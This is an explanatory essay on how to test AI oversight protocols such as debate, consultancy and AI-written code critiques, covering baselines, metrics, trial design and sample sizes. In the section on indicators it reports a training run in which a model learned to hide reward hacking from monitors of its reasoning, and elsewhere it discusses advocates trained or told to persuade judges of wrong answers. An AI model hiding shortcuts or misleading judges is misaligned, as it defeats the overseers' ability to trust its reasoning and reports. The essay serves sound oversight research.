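**The AI system alone.** Someone deciding whether to check an AI system's answers at all needs to compare the protocol with simply accepting those answers, which is a demanding standard. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol without oversight, called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would beat most protocols that relied on a weaker judge's opinion.

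In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a protocol had beaten simply consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer. This is discouraging for a company that wants more accurate answers today, but less decisive for one that wants protection against a system that might deceive it later, because accepting all of the system's answers would fail completely if it did. A trial can examine this by including cases in which the researchers have deliberately made the system wrong, and reporting them separately.

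**The judge alone and the AI system alone.** A protocol seems safe to trust if a person and a model together do better than either does alone. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model outscored both unaided people and the model alone on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Bowman's team thought that careful questioning of the model had contributed.

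Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found signs that people used a simpler strategy on the factual questions, answering the ones they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. People who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than people who reached the wrong one (4.5 versus 5.6 in the original data, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication). People who sent more than one message were also less likely to be right.

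Such a strategy can work well without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, so that she scores 70% alone. A model scores 75%, and does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, her score is

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.85$$

She beats both without ever evaluating anything the model wrote. If a later model knows everything she knows and still scores 75%, she also scores 75% with the same strategy, and her advantage disappears.

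The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also doesn't explain the reading test, where the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. But it gives experimenters a good reason to choose questions whose answers judges are unlikely to know, and to record what the judges believed at the start.

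In consultancy, making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time removes the reward for blind deference, since a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. It also gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But debate could then beat consultancy merely because hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That result would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about whether debate is better than other ways of presenting both sides.

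A stronger comparison gives the judge a separate argument for each of two answers, with no rebuttals. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues used it in 2024 and found it the hardest of their baselines to beat. If debate does no better than this baseline, the judge gains nothing from the rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues used similar arguments, but the judge could also question the chatbot afterwards.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference, which doesn't depend on how often the AI system argues for the wrong answer. They run the protocol on each question twice, once with the AI system defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and calculate

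$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

where $p_T$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system defend it, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the system defend that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes everything either way. The measure is mainly useful for training, where a system should earn more for telling the truth than for lying.

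They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the advocates. To avoid infinite values, they used a version based on the Brier score, which can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on its format, consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and the judge answering alone scored 1.24. Debate therefore led consultancy by about one point but led the judge alone by less than 0.2.

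Consultancy also did much worse than a version in which the judge read a single argument and could not ask questions, which scored 1.23. The researchers suspect that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Different instructions may also have contributed, since the consultant was told that its only goal was to convince the judge and that its arguments need not be correct. The experiment was small, used one judge model, and involved problems the judge could often solve, so its results are weak evidence of how well debate works on harder problems. They do show how much the choice of baseline can exaggerate a result.

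**Equal time or computing.** A protocol usually gives somebody more time to think, and extra thinking may help in any form. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each of the two debaters took three turns, so the judge read six short statements. An equal-computing comparison could ask the same model for six independent answers and take the most common one. For human judges, the time spent on a long debate could instead be used to get another person's opinion. This would be a strong alternative, since averaging just a few British analysts' probabilities removed much of their error.

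A side experiment in *Confirmation bias* shows how extra computing can look like better oversight. The researchers showed a chatbot each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. The chatbot got 75% of the questions right when asked directly and 84.9% when imitating one participant. That participant's conversations were unusually long, and the researchers think they mostly gave the chatbot more room to reconsider its first answer. A fair comparison would have let the chatbot reason for the same length of time without the human example. The 84.9% was also the best result from 192 participants, so it may be partly due to chance.

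### Two ways to summarise the results

Performance gap recovered expresses a protocol's gain as a share of the largest gain that seems possible:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{protocol}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use it to report the effect of training a model through debate. Their baseline was a model trained on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which reached a peak accuracy of 72.63% on mathematics problems. The ceiling was a model trained with the correct answers, which reached 77.30%. Debate reached 74.74%, so it recovered

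$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} \approx 0.45$$

of the gap, or 45%. The same result is a gain of about two percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, and a report should include both, because readers may imagine something much larger when they see only the percentage of the gap.

The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. The recovered share would have been 30% if the baseline had been one point higher and 55% if it had been one point lower. The choice of ceiling matters too. In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, unaided people scored 55%, the chatbot scored 75%, and people who used the chatbot scored 71%. If unaided people are the baseline and the chatbot is the ceiling, people who used the chatbot recovered 80% of the gap, although they would have recovered all of it by copying its answers.

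The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely a judge's verdicts follow the truth. It uses four counts: right answers the judge accepts ($a$), wrong answers she rejects ($b$), wrong answers she accepts ($c$) and right answers she rejects ($d$).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers normally count the result as 0.

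Suppose judges using the Tough protocol see 2,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time. They accept 1,615 of the 1,900 right answers and reject 285. They reject 38 of the 100 wrong answers and accept 62. The coefficient is

$$\frac{1615 \times 38 - 62 \times 285}{\sqrt{1677 \times 1900 \times 100 \times 323}} \approx 0.14$$

Gentle's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.07. Gentle had the higher accuracy with this system, but its judges' verdicts were less correlated with whether answers were right. Accepting every answer scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0 on the MCC, so the MCC avoids the main problem with OpenTrust.

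Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because it uses all four counts (right and wrong answers, each accepted or rejected) and is less affected than accuracy when right answers far outnumber wrong ones. They treat a fall in the judge's MCC during training as a sign of reward hacking. The MCC can fall because a model has learned to get bad answers accepted or because a critic has learned to get good answers rejected.

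The coefficient still depends somewhat on how often the system is right. With the 75% system, Tough's score would be 0.25 and Gentle's 0.13, although their judges would be no better at accepting right answers or rejecting wrong ones. This makes it hard to compare MCCs from experiments that used different shares of wrong answers. The MCC also doesn't reflect what each kind of mistake costs. A company deciding whether to adopt a protocol would therefore learn more from the cost calculation, while the MCC is more useful for tracking whether a judge is getting worse during training.

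### When an indicator improves and its target does not

Ground truth is hard to obtain, so researchers are often tempted to measure something easier to observe, such as how many faults a critic reports or how often a system admits to doing something wrong. These indicators can be useful at first and then stop working once a system learns to change them without changing what they are meant to measure.

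Google found an example in one of its own training runs and disclosed it in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as satisfying the test used for grading without properly solving the problem. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

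During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone monitoring the model by reading that reasoning could have concluded that the penalty was working well, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, so they are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the signs in its solutions tracked the true number. It would have left 11 unmentioned. At the end, it would have taken 126 and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The frequency of the words fell much more, perhaps because the model described each shortcut more briefly or in different terms.

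Google also had a comparison run in which the grading process could not see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training alone, caused the decline in mentions. But the evidence comes from only one pair of small runs, and Google inferred the shortcuts from features of the solutions, which could be misleading.

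A company that trains a system until a critic finds fewer faults could make the same mistake. The answers may have improved, or the system may have learned to write faults that the critic misses. The judge's approval can mislead in the same way. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on approval alone, approval rose while accuracy fell. They could detect the fall in accuracy because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems and did not use them to train either that model or the one trained through debate.

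## Setting up a trial that can show a protocol does not work

Defenders of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) could blame every disappointing experiment on small groups, artificial tasks or analysts who had not followed the steps. A team testing an oversight protocol can prevent most of these objections. It should state its claim and the result that would refute it, choose tasks whose correct answers it can hide, recruit judges like the real ones and assign them at random. It should choose its analysis before seeing any data, stick to it, and repeat the trial when the models change.

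### A claim that can fail

A trial should test a claim specific enough to fail, such as "Reviewers who read an AI-written critique will judge at least five percentage points more code changes correctly than reviewers who have the same time but no critique." "Critiques help code reviewers" is too vague, because some measure will nearly always improve. The team should agree on the outcome, the comparison and the minimum gain before the trial, and base the minimum gain on the time and money the protocol requires.

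Recchia and colleagues made eight predictions for their first experiment, including that people who had talked to the chatbot would be more accurate than the chatbot alone. The researchers knew the chatbot's score in advance, so it was clear what would count as failure. The participants scored lower than the chatbot.

A trial that finds no significant benefit shows that the protocol doesn't work only if the confidence interval excludes any worthwhile gain. Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is five points. If the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3 to +4, the trial has ruled out a worthwhile benefit. If it runs from −6 to +9, the protocol could still be harmful, useless or very good. The analysis should also allow for the possibility that the protocol makes judgment worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than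 the better of the two working alone.

### Where the hidden answers come from

Experts can check realistic questions and agree on the answers, but this is expensive and favours questions that experts can settle, which may be easier to judge than disputed ones. Reusing judgments that experts have already made saves money. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. But the reviewers scored papers, while a judge in this test sees only a proposal, so a sensible plan that was carried out badly could have a misleading label.

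Researchers can also plant errors in work they know is correct, such as a tested program. They then know exactly what the judge should find, and they can make the error as subtle as they like. However, planted errors may differ from the ones an AI system makes by itself. A protocol that catches a planted error, such as a reversed inequality sign, might miss that an AI system's program solves the wrong problem.

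Another option is to wait and see what happens. Forecasts come true or don't, and faulty code may eventually crash. These outcomes are realistic, but they arrive late and depend partly on luck. They are also missing for whatever the judge rejected, since nobody learns whether a rejected code change would have crashed. Some researchers therefore settle for an outcome that is easier to observe. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) used how quickly a paper gathers citations to test whether models could recognise good research, though they suspect this is a flawed substitute.

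In sandwiching, people without expertise use a protocol to get answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model mark those answers. This imitates the situation that worries people, in which the judge knows less than the system, but the experts can still check whether the answers are right. It doesn't test what happens when the system knows more than every expert.

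### When nobody has an answer key

That gap leads to a serious objection. If oversight is meant for systems that surpass all experts, nobody will know the correct answers, so a trial on questions with known answers may seem irrelevant.

The objection is partly right, but it overstates the problem. People can check some superhuman work afterwards. A proof-checking program can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found, and researchers can then insert an error into a readable version and ask judges whether the proof holds. Researchers can also vary the gap in ability between judge and system. If a protocol adds eight points of accuracy when the judge is slightly weaker than the system, five when she is much weaker and one when she is weaker still, nobody should expect it to help with a system far beyond her. If the gain holds steady or grows as the gap widens, there is some reason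 for optimism, though expecting the trend to continue at larger gaps is still an extrapolation.

A trial with known answers is better at ruling protocols out than at proving that they will work on superhuman systems. A protocol that can't help a novice with questions an expert finds easy is unlikely to help the expert with questions nobody can answer. A failed trial doesn't support that conclusion if the judges could have answered the questions unaided, because the protocol then had little to add. Good results on known answers provide little protection against the hardest case, a system that behaves honestly only when it recognises a test.

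Some work has no answer key even at today's level. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tried to build one for choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal. A pair of proposals entered the test only if, after the discussion, one researcher had strong confidence in her scores for both and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside her discussion agreed with her preference 77% of the time.

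The result measures agreement with ten people. A model with better judgment than theirs could score badly, and we could not tell why from the score alone. The filters also removed the closest calls, which may be where a research manager most needs advice. Still, the method is more informative than asking one expert, and transcripts of the discussions show what the disagreements were about. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about questions such as how well a technique would generalise, which only further research could settle.

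### Judges and random assignment

The judges should have the same knowledge, time and incentives as the people who will use the protocol. If the real judge is a model, the trial should use that model with the same settings. Judges should also know roughly as much about the system's reliability as real users do, because someone who expects faults in half the answers will read more suspiciously than someone who expects them in one in fifty.

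A computer should assign who uses the protocol. If reviewers choose for themselves, the careful ones may choose the critique and make it look effective. The computer should also assign each judge's tasks and their order, because order strongly affects some model judges. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points.

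Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main outcome, the sample size, the grounds for excluding participants and the exact analysis. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers will know which results came from exploration. For example, Recchia and colleagues unexpectedly found that arguments for both answers helped people when the chatbot was wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment should make that the main outcome and recruit enough people to test it.

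### How many judgments a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if the true difference is as large as the team supposes. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time without a protocol and 75% with it. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

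independent judgments. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The same sample would also give a useless protocol a 78% chance of producing an interval that excludes a five-point gain, so the trial could show failure about as reliably as success.

Judgments from one person are not independent, because some people are better judges than others. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If each person makes $m$ judgments, the team must multiply its sample by

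$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$$

for 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05. It now needs about 2,430 judgments per group, or 122 people. Asking each person for more judgments helps less than one might hope. With 40 judgments each, the team still needs about 92 people per group, and no amount of extra work per person can bring the number below about 62.

The British experiment on ACH had 25 analysts per group. A trial of that size has 80% power only if the true effect is large, at least about 0.8 standard deviations. With 20 judgments per person, this means accuracy rising from 70% to about 81%. If the protocol had no effect, the 95% interval would typically run from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out a gain that most companies would want.

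Even a well-planned trial may have enough power for only one of its questions. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between people's accuracy and the chatbot's. But comparing people who had read the arguments with people who had not meant splitting the sample into groups of about 96. With groups that size, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, or roughly nine points of accuracy, and the observed difference was four points. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people did not outscore the chatbot, but much weaker evidence that the arguments made no difference.

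Errors in the answer key make a real improvement harder to detect. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, a true rise from 70% to 75% will look like a rise from 66% to 70%. The trial will then need about 2,130 independent judgments per group instead of 1,250. Paying another expert to check the key may therefore cost less than recruiting hundreds of extra judges.

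If everyone judges some tasks with the protocol and others without it, in random order, differences between people cancel out. The trial then needs about 119 people in total instead of 244, provided that the protocol helps everyone about equally. This works only if judges don't apply what they learned from the protocol to the tasks they judge without it. A reviewer who has read ten critiques about missing error handling may start looking for it unprompted, which would make the protocol seem less useful than it is.

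Tasks vary as well as people, so if all the judges see the same 20 code changes, the trial may show only that the critique works on those 20. A better design draws each judge's tasks from a pool of several hundred and uses each task equally often in both groups.

### One component at a time

A protocol often combines several changes, and a trial of the whole package can't show which of them mattered. In *TASTE*, for example, Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only the researchers' strong-confidence scores, raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. Without the confidence filter, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among strong-confidence scores, it rose from 59% to 68%, but the second figure is based on only 65 comparisons, and different scores may have passed the filter each time. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that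 discussion helps confident people correct their mistakes, though it may well do so.

The simplest remedy is to hold everything fixed except what is being tested. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure how well models design experiments separately from how well they write code. Each model therefore planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out. A trial of critiques could likewise show both groups the same code, description and test results, and vary only the critique.

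A factorial design can test two components with the same people. Recchia and colleagues varied both the arguments and a payment for good answers, producing four groups. Everyone contributed to both comparisons, so testing the second component required few extra participants. But testing whether the two components work better together takes a much larger sample than testing either one.

### Checking that judges followed the protocol

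Only five of the 25 British analysts trained in ACH followed its scoring rule. Researchers testing an AI protocol can often observe directly whether reviewers follow it. They can require reviewers to mark each criticism as valid or invalid before giving a verdict, and record how long each reviewer had the critique open.

Researchers should compare everyone assigned to the protocol with everyone assigned to the other group. Dropping the reviewers who ignored the critique would undo the randomisation, since those who read it carefully are probably more careful in general. Including everyone makes the measured effect smaller, so the trial has to be larger. If the critique adds five points for people who use it and only 60% do, the average gain is three points, and the trial needs about 3,550 independent judgments per group instead of the 1,250 it would need if everyone used it. A short pilot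 to make the protocol easier to use could reduce that number enough to justify the effort.

The plan should also state what counts as following the protocol, so that its advocates can't blame a disappointing result on incorrect use, as ACH's defenders could.

### Systems that try to persuade

A trial should test a protocol against both honest mistakes and a system that is trying to get a wrong answer accepted, because the protocol may work well against the first and badly against the second. The easiest way to create the second case is to tell a model to defend a wrong answer, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the model may not do this well, particularly if its training rewarded truthful answers. Judges who reject its weak arguments might still be misled by a system that argues more effectively. In an experiment by Khan and others, which Recchia and colleagues cite, judges agreed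 with a lone AI advocate more often, and became less accurate, as the advocate got stronger.

A more demanding test trains the system to persuade. Recchia and colleagues describe a proposal by Roger in which a model picks an answer and justifies it, an evaluator estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the model receives that probability as its reward. The judges in the trial then see justifications from a model trained to be convincing. Researchers with a smaller budget could generate 50 justifications for each wrong answer and use the one a model judge rates most convincing. In either case, researchers should report the results for these tasks separately, because a good overall average could hide a complete failure on them.

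### Laboratory trials and staged rollouts

In a laboratory trial, researchers choose the tasks and know the answers, so they can measure accuracy directly. They can also include far more errors than judges normally see. To see 1,250 faulty code changes, reviewers must look at 25,000 changes if 5% are faulty, but only 2,500 if half are.

Laboratory trials are less realistic than everyday work. Reviewers who find a fault in every second change are likely to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked through routine requests. Reviewers in a laboratory also have no deadline or colleague waiting for approval. A laboratory trial can establish that a protocol is able to improve verdicts, but not that it will do so when reviewers are busy six months later.

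A staged rollout tests that more directly. In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually starts using the protocol, at a randomly chosen time. Norwegian hospitals used this design to test a surgical checklist. A company with 12 teams of code reviewers could have two more teams start using critiques each month for six months. Researchers would then compare teams that have started with teams that haven't in the same month. Suppose a better coding model arrives in April and lowers the share of faulty changes that get through on every team. Researchers who only compared results before and after the rollout would credit the critiques with that improvement. Comparing teams within the same month avoids this mistake.

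In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers usually have to rely on later outcomes, such as crashes and reversed changes, so they won't know whether some verdicts were right. Reviewers within a team resemble each other, so thousands of reviews from 12 teams provide much less information than the same number of independent reviews would. If the new model in April makes the critique more or less useful, the trial will average two different effects. Every team is also due to end up with the protocol, which can make it awkward to withdraw after a bad result, so the company should agree beforehand to pause the rollout if the protocol is doing harm.

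A company that can afford both should run the laboratory trial first, because it is faster and exposes nobody to a bad protocol. During the rollout, it can then plant a small number of known faults in the live work, with an automatic block that keeps them out of use. These faults give it some ground truth under real conditions and at a realistic fault rate.

### Why results expire

A trial tests a particular system with a particular critic and judge. A newer system may make fewer mistakes, so the protocol has fewer to catch, or its mistakes may be harder to see. A newer critic may find more faults or describe imaginary ones more convincingly. Any of these changes could turn a useful protocol into a waste of time, or the reverse.

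How fast AI models improve depends on the measure. Sherburn compared how much computing 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 and human experts each needed for experiments to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, the same models' performance doubles about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A company could therefore have good reason to repeat a trial within a few months or reasonably wait a year, depending on which ability its protocol relies on.

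Newer models are not necessarily better judges. On *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other leading models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A company that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 for judging research proposals might have got worse advice.

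But these scores are too uncertain to rank the models. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the uncertainty is even greater because the pairs share proposals. If all 19 models in the August comparison had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% roughly four times in ten. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, but those scores come from the same 92 pairs.

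Low scores can also have a systematic cause. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only about 23% on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points across models. A small change in what the judge sees can therefore matter more than a new model, so a team that changes its instructions should repeat the trial too.

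Repeating a trial requires tasks that were not in the new model's training data. Sherburn keeps the *TasteVal* tasks private for this reason. A team should hold back some of its own tasks and never send them to a model outside a trial.

### A trial plan for a code-review critique

Suppose a company's engineers review code changes written by an AI system, and the company is considering showing them an AI-written critique of each change. The engineers currently judge about 70% of test cases correctly. The plan below uses the sample size calculated earlier.

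| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The critique raises the share of correct verdicts by at least five points. |
| Refuting result | The upper end of the 95% interval for the gain is below five points. |
| Tasks | 400 AI-written changes, half sound and half faulty. Two senior engineers check each one. Of the 200 faulty changes, 80 have faults that caused trouble in past use, 80 have planted faults, and 40 come from a model rewarded for getting faulty code approved. |
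| Judges | 244 engineers who review code in their normal work. Each sees 20 changes, ten of them faulty, for 15 minutes each. |
| Assignment | A computer puts 122 engineers in each group and balances the changes between them. |
| Comparison | Both groups get the same code, description, test results and time. Only one group gets the critique. |
| Following the protocol | Engineers mark every criticism as valid or invalid before the verdict. The main analysis includes everyone, whether or not they do this. |
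| Analysis | Difference in correct verdicts, allowing for repeated judgments by each engineer and of each change. The company also reports sound changes accepted and faulty changes rejected. |
| Persuasive cases | Reported separately. The trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points here. |
| Halfway check | After 61 engineers per group, stop and drop the critique if the upper end of the interval is below five points. Stop and accept the claim of a benefit if accuracy is higher with the critique and p is below .005. Otherwise continue. |
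| Final decision | Drop the critique if the result meets the refuting condition. Accept that it helps if accuracy is higher and p is below .048. Otherwise record the result as inconclusive, and do not add engineers to the same trial. |
| Expiry | Repeat the first half with unseen changes whenever the coding model, the critic or its instructions change, and after six months in any case. |

The trial takes about 1,220 hours of engineers' time, so the company should run it only if it would otherwise spend much more than that on reading critiques. The strict threshold at the halfway check compensates for checking the data twice. A team that checked the data five times, at equal intervals, and stopped as soon as p fell below .05 would have a 14% chance of concluding that a useless protocol had an effect.

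Halfway through, the interval will extend about five points on either side of the estimate, so the company will drop the critique if the estimated gain is zero or less. If the critique is useless, the trial has about an even chance of ending there, which would save about 600 hours. If the critique really adds five points, there is about a one in forty chance that the company will drop it then. If the trial runs to the end, an estimated gain between about 1.5 and 3.5 points will be inconclusive, and the company will have to decide without proof or run a new, larger trial.

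## What the evidence shows about debate between AI systems

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Its defender has to stay consistent under attack, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If this assumption holds, a debater arguing for the truth should beat an equally capable opponent more often than not.

Most experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the truthful debater wins, so a score of 50% means that arguing for the right answer gave no advantage.

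The experiments of 2022 to 2024 mostly used questions about stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer them. Later researchers hid the story from the judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with such debates than with consultancy, at least when the debaters were human. Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains with AI debaters in 2024, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Kenton and others ran debates without a hidden text and got mixed results. Debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly. These experiments suggest that debate can bring a hidden fact to the judge's attention. But the office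 manager can read Monday's letter herself and doesn't know the law, so the experiments without a hidden text are closer to her situation.

### People as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported 507 human judgments from five experiments. Participants read two statements about a scientific or technical subject, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft, chose the one they believed and said how confident they were. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The debaters' only advantage was greater knowledge of the subject, since they had no document that was hidden from the participants. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject, such as that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.

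The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate comes from 92 of the 507 people. This group began below chance and the consultancy group did not, so part of the rise could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to move closer to the average when measured again.

To estimate this effect, suppose that people changed their answers without any regard to the truth. If a share $s$ of them change, and their initial accuracy is $a$, the expected gain in accuracy is

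$$G = s(1-a) - sa = s(1 - 2a)$$

Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 54 were wrong. Afterwards, 19 had moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so 25% had changed their answers. If people had switched regardless of whether they were right, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.25 × (1 − 0.826), or about four of the 16 percentage points. Such switching would explain the whole gain only if 94% of the participants had changed their answers. In fact, about 35% of the people who began wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who began right. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred such experiments.

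Two of the other groups provide a better check: 127 people who read a debate before discussing it with each other, and 105 who read one before discussing it with two AI models. Everyone gave a verdict after the debate and before the discussion. After the debate, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among the 127 and from 50% to 54% among the 105. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the correct verdict and 25 switching away from it. Regression to the mean would account for less than one point of the rise. The benefit is therefore probably real, but ten points is a better estimate than 16.

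The final accuracy is still not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval is about 47% to 67% for the original 92 people, which includes 50%, and about 53% to 64% for all 324. The truthful debater had an advantage but lost about four debates in ten.

The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker. The 324 people who read debates finished ten points ahead of the 80 who used consultancy, but the interval runs from about −2 to +22 points. Carro and colleagues also ran the protocols as separate experiments and paid an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate, so the participants may have differed in other ways. The consultancy results are still a reason for caution, because people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy did not improve. Of the 80 people, 34 changed their answers after talking to a single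 persuasive adviser, 18 of them from right to wrong.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different part of the same subject. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers say suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions. That may be true, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also consistent with guessing.

Combining people's verdicts seems more promising than having them discuss the verdicts. The majority verdict of three people who had read the same debate was correct 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62% rather than 63%, but made people more confident.

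People who know little about a subject may be easier to correct than people with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or one copy assigned to argue for a single answer, and judged the claim again. The AI systems could quote from relevant scientific sources.

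Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. Regression to the mean can't explain the gain from debate, because the judges began above 50%. They changed their answers in 26% of the debates, and if those changes had been unrelated to the truth, accuracy would have fallen by about seven points. This makes the experiment stronger evidence for debate than the better-known rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, although 448 sessions with 68 people provide less information than 448 independent judgments would.

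Debate also produced a better Brier score than consultancy (0.231 compared with 0.335, where lower is better), but the baseline was poor. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure. If they had given 70% confidence to every verdict after a debate, they would have scored about 0.21.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Debate outperformed consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = .2). The gaps differ because consultancy lowered accuracy in the mainstream group from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised it among sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on people's views was also inconclusive (p = .13).

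Their detailed results make it possible to estimate how good a single adviser would have to be to match a debate. After a session with a consultant who defended the truth, people were right 84% of the time. After one with a consultant who defended a falsehood, they were right 37% of the time. If the adviser is right on a share $p$ of the claims, their accuracy should be

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p)$$

which reaches debate's 70.1% when $p$ is about 0.70. An adviser that is right more often than that would do better than the debate, if people responded to it as they did to these consultants. The experiment fixed $p$ at about one half, which is a fair test of protection against an adviser that may well be lying. A company choosing between a debate and an ordinary assistant needs to know how often its assistant is right.

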